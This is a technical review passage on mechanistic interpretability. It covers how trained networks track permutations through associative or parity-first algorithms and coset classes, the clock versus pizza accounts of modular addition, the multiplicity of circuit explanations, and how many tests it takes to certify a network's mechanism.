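| Parallel | a short prefix up to a fixed layer, then all 8 | all 8 from a fixed layer | perfect from a fixed layer |
| Associative | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 | improves with the state probe or not at all |
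| Parity, then associative | 2, 4, 8, but these restore the parity only if all 8 are included | 2, 4, 8 | perfect from an early layer |

The last row follows from storing the parity separately. If the corrupted permutation has the opposite parity from the original, the early layers write the wrong parity at position 8, and restoring positions 1 to 4 after the second layer then brings back the rest of the answer but not the parity. If the two permutations have the same parity, this restores the whole answer. The patching plot, averaged over both kinds of pair, should have a middle region where the answer is about half restored.

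### Two signatures appear

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. They also trained larger Pythia models and versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, some from random weights.

Every classified model matched either the associative signature or the signature of parity followed by a scan. Each model's patching and probing results matched the same signature. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training data could end up in different groups.

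The lack of a sequential signature is not surprising, because Pythia-160M has 12 layers and adding one permutation per layer would take it only to the thirteenth of a hundred. The lack of a parallel signature is more informative for three objects, because a fixed-depth method exists and the models learned only the part that counts parity.

Attention patterns provide separate evidence. The parity-first models had parity heads, which attended mainly to odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. With three objects, the best head scored 90.1% in a parity-first model and 3.3% in an associative one; with five, the scores were 83.6% and 5.9%. In the associative models, strong attention links formed a tree whose branches reached further back with each layer, although extra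 links crossed the tree.

The hidden states of parity-first models also differed. For three objects, the six arrangements lay at the corners of a triangular prism, with the even ones on one triangular face and the odd ones on the other. The pairing of even and odd arrangements across the two faces varied between models.

The two groups also made different errors. Both were almost perfect on sequences up to about the training length and much worse on longer ones. In the associative models, accuracy on the parity and on the full arrangement fell below 98% at the same length, while in the parity-first models the parity stayed accurate at greater lengths than the arrangement. During training, the parity-first models got the parity right over all 100 positions before the arrangements, whereas the associative models improved on both together. The associative models also tended to learn faster and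 to work on longer sequences.

Counting may not generalize to unfamiliar counts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on parity with equal shares of 0s and 1s, and accuracy dropped when they changed the share or tested unusual numbers of 1s. This would be expected if the network counts the 1s and has learned which counts are odd, because it would not have learned the parity of counts absent from training. An LSTM's accuracy stayed perfect. In the parity-first models of Li and colleagues, however, the count was more robust than the scan for the remainder, which failed first.

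Li and colleagues stress that the signatures are necessary but not sufficient conditions for an algorithm. For instance, a network that combined three stretches at a time would need exponentially longer prefixes in deeper layers, as would one that combined pairs. Only an accurate measurement of the growth rate would distinguish the two.

### Steering the choice

Which algorithm a model learned depended more on its architecture and starting weights than on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-first algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-first one if they were not.

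Li and colleagues could change which algorithm a model learned by first training it on another task. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-first algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models that otherwise tended to learn the associative one. Models that started from random weights always learned the associative algorithm if they first learned to predict the next word in artificial documents, whose only words were the six permutations and whose word frequencies depended on hidden topics. Documents of random permutations had no effect. In these experiments, the researchers classified models by their accuracy on different lengths after 10,000 training steps, not by the full patching and probing signatures, so the results depend on how well that accuracy indicates the algorithm.

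A scan should reuse the same components at every length, but whether a model learns to do this may depend on the training objective. Li and colleagues required an answer after every permutation, whereas models in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) had to give only the final product of a sequence. That paper's results on five objects suggest that transformers learned largely separate solutions for each length, and that Mamba, a recurrent model, did so to a lesser extent.

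It is also unclear whether language models track objects in ordinary text by a scan. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and asked what one box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last word detected whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, but probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%. If the model applied the instructions one by one, the box's earlier contents would appear in earlier layers, and they did not. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects in parallel when the question arrives. They suspect that this works because the instructions name the objects, whereas a permutation names only places.

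Reordering is still difficult for current models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tasks by the kind of update they involve. The lowest kind sets a variable to a given value, as a generating or blocking column sets the carry. The next adds to the variable's current value, and the highest swaps two variables. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models did well when updates only set values, but on the two harder kinds they fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

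### Models that track only a class of arrangements

A parity-first model that never learned the second part would still track parity. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) shows that many networks stop at a partial solution like this, and that one can tell from their accuracy how much they have learned.

They describe partial knowledge with cosets. Among the permutations of three objects, "no change" and L both leave the third object, C, where it started, and together they form a subgroup, a set of permutations closed under combination and reversal. Following both with the same further permutation produces two arrangements with C in the same place. Such a set is a right coset, and there are three:

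- C first: CAB, CBA
- C second: ACB, BCA
- C third: ABC, BAC

A machine that reads one permutation at a time can track these classes. For example, if C is second and the next permutation is R, C moves to third, wherever A and B are.

The same classes do not work for a scan. Suppose the first stretch moves C from third place to second, and the machine has summarised the next stretch only by where it sends the object in third place. That summary doesn't include where an object in second place goes, so the machine can't combine the two stretches. Parity classes do combine, since odd followed by odd always gives even. Classes that combine like this form a quotient. Zhang and Li prove that a summary must correspond to a quotient if it is used to join arbitrary stretches, but can use any division into right cosets if it only needs updating by one permutation at a time.

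The test used small transformers trained from scratch on sequences of 100 permutations. The models got short prefixes right, but later in the sequence they settled at a stable level of partial accuracy. If a model finds the right class but cannot distinguish the members of that class, its accuracy should be one divided by the size of the class. This formula has no adjustable parameters.

The main example, A₄, consists of the 12 even permutations of four objects. There are three ways to divide four places into two pairs, and every even permutation moves these three pairings around a cycle by zero, one or two steps. The steps can be added in any order, and their total sorts the 12 arrangements into three classes of four. A model that tracks only this total should therefore find the exact arrangement 25% of the time. At positions 17 to 100, one model found the right class 99.96% of the time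 and the exact arrangement 24.98% of the time, and it gave the arrangements within the class almost equal probabilities.

The table shows how often models were exactly right when they had the right class.

| Permutations in the input | What the model tracks | Class size | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, three objects | parity | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| Even, four objects | steps of the three pairings | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
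| All, four objects | parity | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| All, five objects | parity | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

None of these classes depends on the order of the permutations. Zhang and Li prove that, for sequences of three or more permutations, a model given only how many times each permutation occurs can determine these classes with certainty, but nothing finer. With random inputs, its best possible accuracy falls towards one over the class size as the sequence gets longer. On prefixes longer than those the models could solve exactly, shuffling the earlier permutations hardly changed their outputs, which supports this explanation. One transformer trained differently kept some information about order, sorting the 24 arrangements of four objects into six classes of four.

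These transformers stopped learning at a point where the parity-first models of Li and colleagues continued. Depth is part of the reason, since a scan by pairs in four layers covers only 16 permutations, but three 12-layer transformers also failed to track five objects exactly. Longer training did not help much either. After five million updates, one model for four objects was reliably exact only on the first nine permutations. Zhang and Li found that the training signals that would separate the members of a class largely cancel when averaged over examples, but their tests of whether this keeps the models stuck were inconclusive.

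### Recurrent networks pass through finer classes

Recurrent networks of similar size behaved differently. Zhang and Li trained three GRUs on all permutations of five objects, and each went through the same stages. It first learned the parity of the permutation, which leaves 60 possible arrangements. It then also tracked the position of one object, which leaves 12, and then the position of a second, which leaves three. Accuracy levelled off near 1/60, 1/12 and 1/3 at these stages. Two of the GRUs then learned to track the arrangement exactly, and the third remained at 1/3.

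The classes after the parity stage are cosets but not quotients, so a scan could not use them. Five four-layer transformers trained on the same task all ended with parity alone, and none showed such a class at any of 7,430 checks during training. The contrast with the recurrent networks fits the proof, but Zhang and Li treat it as an observation rather than a law about architectures. One transformer that fed its output back into its own input did pass through such a stage, but the same design started from other random weights did not. The recurrent networks' stages also depended on the learning rate, and Zhang and Li added the lower rate for the GRUs after seeing the higher one fail.

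The even permutations of five objects separate the two kinds of class most clearly, because they have no quotient that keeps only part of the information about the arrangement. Transformers stayed at chance. Six recurrent networks, three LSTMs and three GRUs, passed through a stage in which they tracked the places of two objects, which divides the 60 arrangements into 5 × 4 = 20 classes of three. During these stages, on average 97% of wrong answers still put both objects in the right places, which is stronger evidence for the classes than accuracy alone.

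### Swapping the class between two sequences

Zhang and Li then tested whether the six networks used these classes. They first averaged the hidden states for each of the 20 classes and found the few directions along which the averages differed most. Four networks needed three directions, and two LSTMs needed seven.

Next, they took pairs of sequences, a donor and a recipient, that were in different classes at position 50. They replaced the recipient's hidden state with the donor's along those few directions only, then let the network read the recipient's remaining 50 permutations. Suppose the two objects are in places 1 and 4 in the donor and 2 and 5 in the recipient. If the next permutation moves every object one place to the right, with the last moving to the front, a successful transfer should give places 2 and 5, whereas the recipient's own state would give 3 and 1.

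The researchers tested each network at three points in training. When they replaced only the few directions, 90.0% to 99.9% of the later predictions followed the donor. Replacing the whole state of that layer raised this share by at most 2.5 percentage points. When they replaced everything except those directions, 89.1% to 99.9% of predictions followed the recipient. In a check on two networks, substituting random states of the same size made only about 4% to 6.5% of predictions follow the donor, close to the 5% expected by chance.

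This test is stricter than restoring a single answer, because the transferred class must respond correctly to 50 further inputs. It doesn't show how the network computes each update. In the four networks with three directions, however, the 20 averages lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each input permutation moved them as a rotation of that solid would. Individual hidden states followed these rotations less closely.

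### Transformers that write out each arrangement

A transformer can get around the limit set by its depth by writing down every intermediate arrangement, since it can then read the last one and apply one more permutation. This is the sequential algorithm, with one output token per step instead of one layer. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-like models to do this on the 60 even permutations of five objects and looked for a finite-state machine inside them.

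The model writes the states in its output, so we don't need to find the layer where each running product emerges. But the output doesn't show how the model looks up the next state. Activation patching traced this lookup mainly to the feed-forward layers near the end of the network, at the position of the last written arrangement. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs of a current arrangement and a next permutation, and exactly 60 pairs lead to each new arrangement.

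For each neuron, the researchers listed the 60 pairs for which it contributed most and compared them with the 60 pairs that lead to each arrangement. They assigned a neuron to an arrangement if at least 12 pairs matched; chance would give one match. They could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer, and about 15.5% matched perfectly. Pairs activated nearly the same neurons if they led to the same arrangement, and different neurons otherwise.

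This is weaker evidence for a state machine than it looks, because the last layer has to output the next arrangement, so its neurons would group by arrangement however the model computed the answer. The test of 12 matches in 60 is also lenient.

Altering the written arrangements is more informative. Changing any arrangement before the latest hardly affected the next answer, but changing the latest one cut accuracy to 1.7%. A state machine should behave this way, because its next state depends only on its current one. A state machine should always be wrong when the latest arrangement is changed, since the same permutation never takes two different arrangements to the same result. A sharper test would count how often the model's answer follows from the false arrangement. After training on sequences with such errors, the models got 89.6% right by recovering the true arrangement from hidden states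 at the previous step, so they no longer relied only on what was written.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on only some of the permutations, such as those that cycle three objects, and tested them on mixtures of all 60. The models remained accurate, which rules out shortcuts that depend on which permutations occur together in the input. They did much worse on sequences longer than those in training. A model trained on sequences of up to 20 permutations got 99% right at length 20, 53% at length 23 and none at length 30, while an LSTM made no errors at any of these lengths.

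A state machine has no such limit, but a transformer also has to find the right permutation in the input at every step. If its attention heads fetched the wrong one, the neurons for the wrong arrangement would become active. Zhang and colleagues found that the match between active neurons and correct arrangements broke down beyond the training length, but they do not establish why.

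## Clock and pizza: when more than one account fits a network

Li, Guo and Andreas could tell apart the algorithms they compared because each would produce different patching and probing results. Researchers have studied a pair of proposed algorithms for modular addition even more closely, but they still disagree about whether the two are different.

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, the modulus. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In base 12, 8 + 6 gives the digit 2 and a carry of 1, and modular addition keeps the digit and discards the carry.

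### Two ways to add on a circle

Both algorithms put the number t on a circle at an angle of 360° × kt/n, where n is the modulus and k, the frequency, is the number of times the angle goes round the circle as t goes from 0 to n. With n = 12 and k = 1, as on a clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network stores each point as a cosine and a sine, so 8 is (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is (−1, 0).

The clock algorithm adds the angles: 240° + 180° = 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. To do this with cosines and sines, a network needs two identities:

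cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

For 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock, the angle-addition formulas give 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 60°. To use these formulas, the network has to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from one position by a weight that can depend on another. Kantamneni and Tegmark named the method they found in GPT-J after this Clock algorithm.

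Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks average the two points instead. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210°. All pairs that add up to 2 modulo 12 have midpoints on the line through the centre that joins 1 and 7. Each of the 12 possible answers has its own line, and the area around each line forms a pair of opposite pizza slices. To get the answer, the network must determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

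One way to do this is to double the midpoint's angle, since 2 × 210° = 420°. For a midpoint (x, y), absolute values give a good approximation:

new x = |x| − |y|

new y = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2.

For 8 + 6, the result is (0.32, 0.61), at about 63°, and the nearest number is 2. A feed-forward layer can easily compute absolute values, so the pizza algorithm needs no multiplication.

### Why the difference between the inputs matters

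Let w = 360° × k/n. The two algorithms give each possible answer c these scores:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both scores are highest when c is the correct answer. The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle. The table shows the score of the correct answer for four sums that equal 2 modulo 12.

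| Sum | Difference between inputs | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The points for 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The centre lies on all 12 lines, so a pizza with one circle can't solve this sum. Networks solve such sums by using several circles with different frequencies, because inputs that are far apart on one circle may be close together on another. On a circle with k = 2, for example, 10 and 4 are both at 240°.

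Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, which is odd, so no two inputs are exactly opposite. When they restricted a pizza network to one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4%, while a clock network got every sum right.

### Measuring which algorithm a network uses

Zhong and colleagues based two metrics on these differences. One, distance irrelevance, measures how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs. To calculate it, they group the sums by that difference, take the standard deviation of the correct answer's score within each group, and divide the average of these deviations by the standard deviation over all sums. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm. Values above about 0.4 are typical of the clock algorithm.

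Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly an answer's score responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. It is the cosine similarity of the two responses, averaged over 100 random cases. A pizza network adds the two vectors before doing anything else with them, so the score responds to both in the same way. In a clock network, the effect of changing one vector depends on the value of the other.

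They applied both metrics to two one-layer transformers. One had ordinary attention, and the other had to attend equally to every position.

| Attention | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99.4% | 0.17 | pizza |
| Ordinary | 33.4% | 0.85 | clock |

A formula's fit to the scores is weaker evidence. When the equal-attention network used a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, but the clock formula still explained 75% because the two formulas share a factor.

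The researchers then trained networks whose attention was a mixture of the two kinds. Networks with little ordinary attention learned the pizza, and those above a certain threshold learned the clock. The threshold was higher for wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than attention, since an attention weight remains a single number. Some networks may combine the two algorithms by using different circles in different ways.

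These results cover only networks that place numbers on circles. Among transformers that solved the task, 34% of those with one layer met the researchers' criterion for this, as did at most 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms of those networks for later study.

### One algorithm or two

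The Chinese remainder theorem gives another way to add modulo 12. The sum 8 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. The only whole number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 2, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of this procedure.

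An approximate version is needed because a prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself. With a modulus of 60 and a frequency of 3, the numbers 0, 20 and 40 share one point on the circle, and all three leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 20. With a modulus of 59, they are neighbouring points about 6° apart. A neuron that responds to one part of this circle therefore responds to a group of numbers that almost share a remainder. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and only the correct answer fits well with all the groups.

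McCracken and colleagues prove that a small number of frequencies is enough. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that with five random frequencies, the correct answer has at least a 90% probability of scoring more than 0.5 above every other answer, where the maximum score is 5. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, as did the number their trained networks learned.

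Their theory assumes that each neuron in the first layer receives the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. This assumption held well in clocks, pizzas and plain feed-forward networks. In the feed-forward networks, the researchers could replace every neuron's input with such waves without losing accuracy. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, and argue that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. They compared hundreds of trained networks, analysing all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency as a group. In networks with equal attention and those with ordinary attention, the inputs to these neurons formed the same disc of summed points, as in the pizza algorithm, and the neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close.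 They found the disc even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

These findings do not directly contradict the metrics. Zhong and colleagues measured the final scores and how they respond to the input vectors, and both depend on attention and on everything after the first layer of neurons. Two networks could form the same disc and still process it differently. The disagreement is mainly about which of these measurements should define the algorithm.

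In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) distinguish a network's algorithm from its circuit, the way its neurons carry out that algorithm. They trained feed-forward networks on addition modulo 31. With standard training, the first hidden layer used the equivalent of about 154 of its 256 neurons. When they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, that layer used about 254. Both networks passed the same tests for an algorithm that adds angles on circles, although test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6% with rescaling.

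Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on the level of description.

| Level | Two networks match if | Clock and pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | they give the same output for every input | match |
| General strategy | they combine several rough remainders | match, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Operation on each circle | they combine the two points in the same way | differ |
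| Neurons | the same number of neurons share the work | can differ even between two clocks |

McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues more generally that no single level is the truly mechanistic one, and that researchers should judge a description by how well it supports prediction and intervention. By that standard the difference between clock and pizza matters, because only the pizza formula predicts that noise should cause errors first on sums whose inputs are nearly opposite. The remainder account predicts how many frequencies a network needs for a larger modulus, but not which sums will be hardest for it.

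### Counting every explanation of a small network

The clock and pizza accounts at least make different predictions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations can pass the same tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, then searched it for explanations in two ways.

They first found 85 circuits, here meaning subsets of neurons and connections that give the right answers when everything else is deleted. For each circuit, they tried to label every neuron with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", whose output could be read from the neuron's activation. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent sets of labels.

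In the other search, they started from two candidate algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for groups of neurons that matched the steps of each under activation patching. A network could compute exclusive-or by different intermediate steps, because it is true if "A or B" holds but "A and B" does not, and also if "A without B" or "B without A" holds. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

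As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

Explanations are unusually easy to find for exclusive-or because it has only four possible inputs. Apart from added noise, each neuron takes at most four values, and many labels will fit them. An adder with 65,536 input pairs would restrict the labels much more. But the problem also occurs outside logic gates. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

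These counts support Sun and Toneva's warning that a good probe or patching score does not prove that a network runs the proposed algorithm. The warning also applies to the skeleton shared by the addition models. Wrong predictions about patching still rule out an algorithm, and researchers can still compare two named algorithms using an intervention for which their predictions differ.

A toy example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how better-chosen interventions can remove the ambiguity. Two internal nodes each copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone reproduces the network's behaviour, so choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between them. But if the input is 0 and a researcher sets one node to 1, the output becomes 1. An explanation that includes only the other node would predict 0, so only the explanation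 with both nodes predicts the output correctly under every intervention.

### Different circuits in language models

In language models too, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves. Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the training text. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

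Their method can detect a real difference between circuits. They also trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Using the method, they found that these circuits differed in function as well as structure. Their analysis did not cover individual token positions or features inside a component.

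The result may not hold everywhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained models and found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Ablating neurons by setting them to zero and by replacing their activations with those from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

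### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If many descriptions fit one network, two researchers may describe the same computation differently. Sun and Toneva avoid this problem by using their altered copies to compare two networks directly.

If the two networks run the same algorithm, each copy's hidden states should be closer to its original's than to the other network's only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If they are always closer to the original's, the score is 0. Two sets of hidden states are closer when a linear map from one to the other leaves less error.

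Besides hand-built transformers, Sun and Toneva tested the method on GPT-2 and Pythia models of different sizes. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Other researchers had already found that the two families use different circuits. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. This gives researchers some reason to apply results from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

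The method depends on correctly identifying the parts that do not matter, so errors in finding the circuit carry over into the comparison. A linear map may also miss similarities between curved arrangements of hidden states. Sun and Toneva argue that equivalence makes sense only relative to a chosen level of abstraction. Their test could therefore support a claim that several adders share an algorithm, but it would not identify that algorithm or settle whether clock and pizza count as the same one.

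### What a finite number of experiments can establish

A separate problem is that researchers test only some of the possible inputs. He and colleagues calculate how many interventions a claim about a network's mechanism requires. They define the information distance D as the average evidence that one trial gives against the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. If D is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually, and has a probability of at most α of confirming a false one, needs on average at least

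ln(1/α) / D trials.

Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of attention heads changes the answer as predicted in more than 90% of cases, and α is 5%. The formula gives at least 180 swaps if the true rate is 95%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. Even a true claim can take many swaps to confirm when the true rate is close to the threshold.

The researchers also built a recurrent network and a chain without recurrence that have the same output probabilities at a given delay, so D is zero for any experiment that only sets the input and reads the output at that delay. When they recorded one internal unit, the odds reached 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

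They then tested claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered each claim in advance, along with how much testing they expected it to need, and confirmed 220 of 223. Showing that some pair of heads is enough requires finding only one such pair, but showing that no smaller set works requires ruling out every smaller set, which took about 1,000 interventions for single heads and 100,000 to 300,000 for pairs.

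These results show the risk in the common practice of measuring a circuit's accuracy on a batch of prompts and reporting the result as fact. With 100 prompts, this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. The results still support patching as a method, since the confirmed claims all rest on interventions. The guarantees apply to the chosen kind of prompt and to a precise numerical claim, such as how many heads are enough. They don't identify the algorithm those heads run.

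### What examples alone cannot establish

Testing only answers is much harder. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, ask how many correct answers it takes to prove that a network computes the intended function. They assume that the tester knows the class of possible networks but sees only inputs and outputs. A set of examples is a proof if every network in the class that gets them right also gets every other input right.

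Their argument uses networks with hidden exceptions. For example, a circuit that checks whether a proposed sum of two n-bit numbers is correct can be changed, with one extra gate, to accept any answer when the first number equals one particular value. This gives 2ⁿ faulty circuits, each wrong only on its own value. One example can expose at most one of them, so a proof that rules them all out needs at least 2ⁿ examples. For 64-bit numbers, that is about 18 billion billion. The researchers prove a similar result for transformers with one more attention head and six more state coordinates than they need.

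They also found such errors in ordinary training. They trained 150 transformers to check sums at each of three lengths, with extra supervision on the sum bits and carries. They then tested the models on further sums after the models had passed large checks without a mistake.

| Length of the numbers | Models with errors | Median errors per faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 10 of 150 | 5 |
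| 12 bits | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

The ten faulty 10-bit models all failed on different inputs. Ten well-chosen examples would have exposed them all, but random sampling would have needed about three million for a 95% chance of doing so.

The theorem covers every network that the class allows, including ones that training might never produce, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether training makes the problem easier. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that examine a network's internals. For example, the three-unit adder of Lan and colleagues has a proof that covers all lengths because its weights are known. Patching on sampled inputs reveals more than a network's answers do, but it could also miss a component that becomes active only for one rare input.

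### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. They cite a dispute about distributed alignment search, the method that Chang and colleagues compared with PLOT. Critics had pointed out that swapping directions in the hidden states can activate pathways the network does not normally use, which would misrepresent its mechanism. Defenders answered, in part, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and change what the network does. Méloux and colleagues also note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

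The comparison with physics works only if the rival explanations agree on every case that matters. Explanations of a network have usually passed a limited set of tests and may disagree on the next one. Any correct account of which neurons a modular adder uses is enough to guide pruning. But predicting whether the adder will fail on an untested sum requires choosing between the clock and pizza formulas, because they give different answers for inputs that are nearly opposite.
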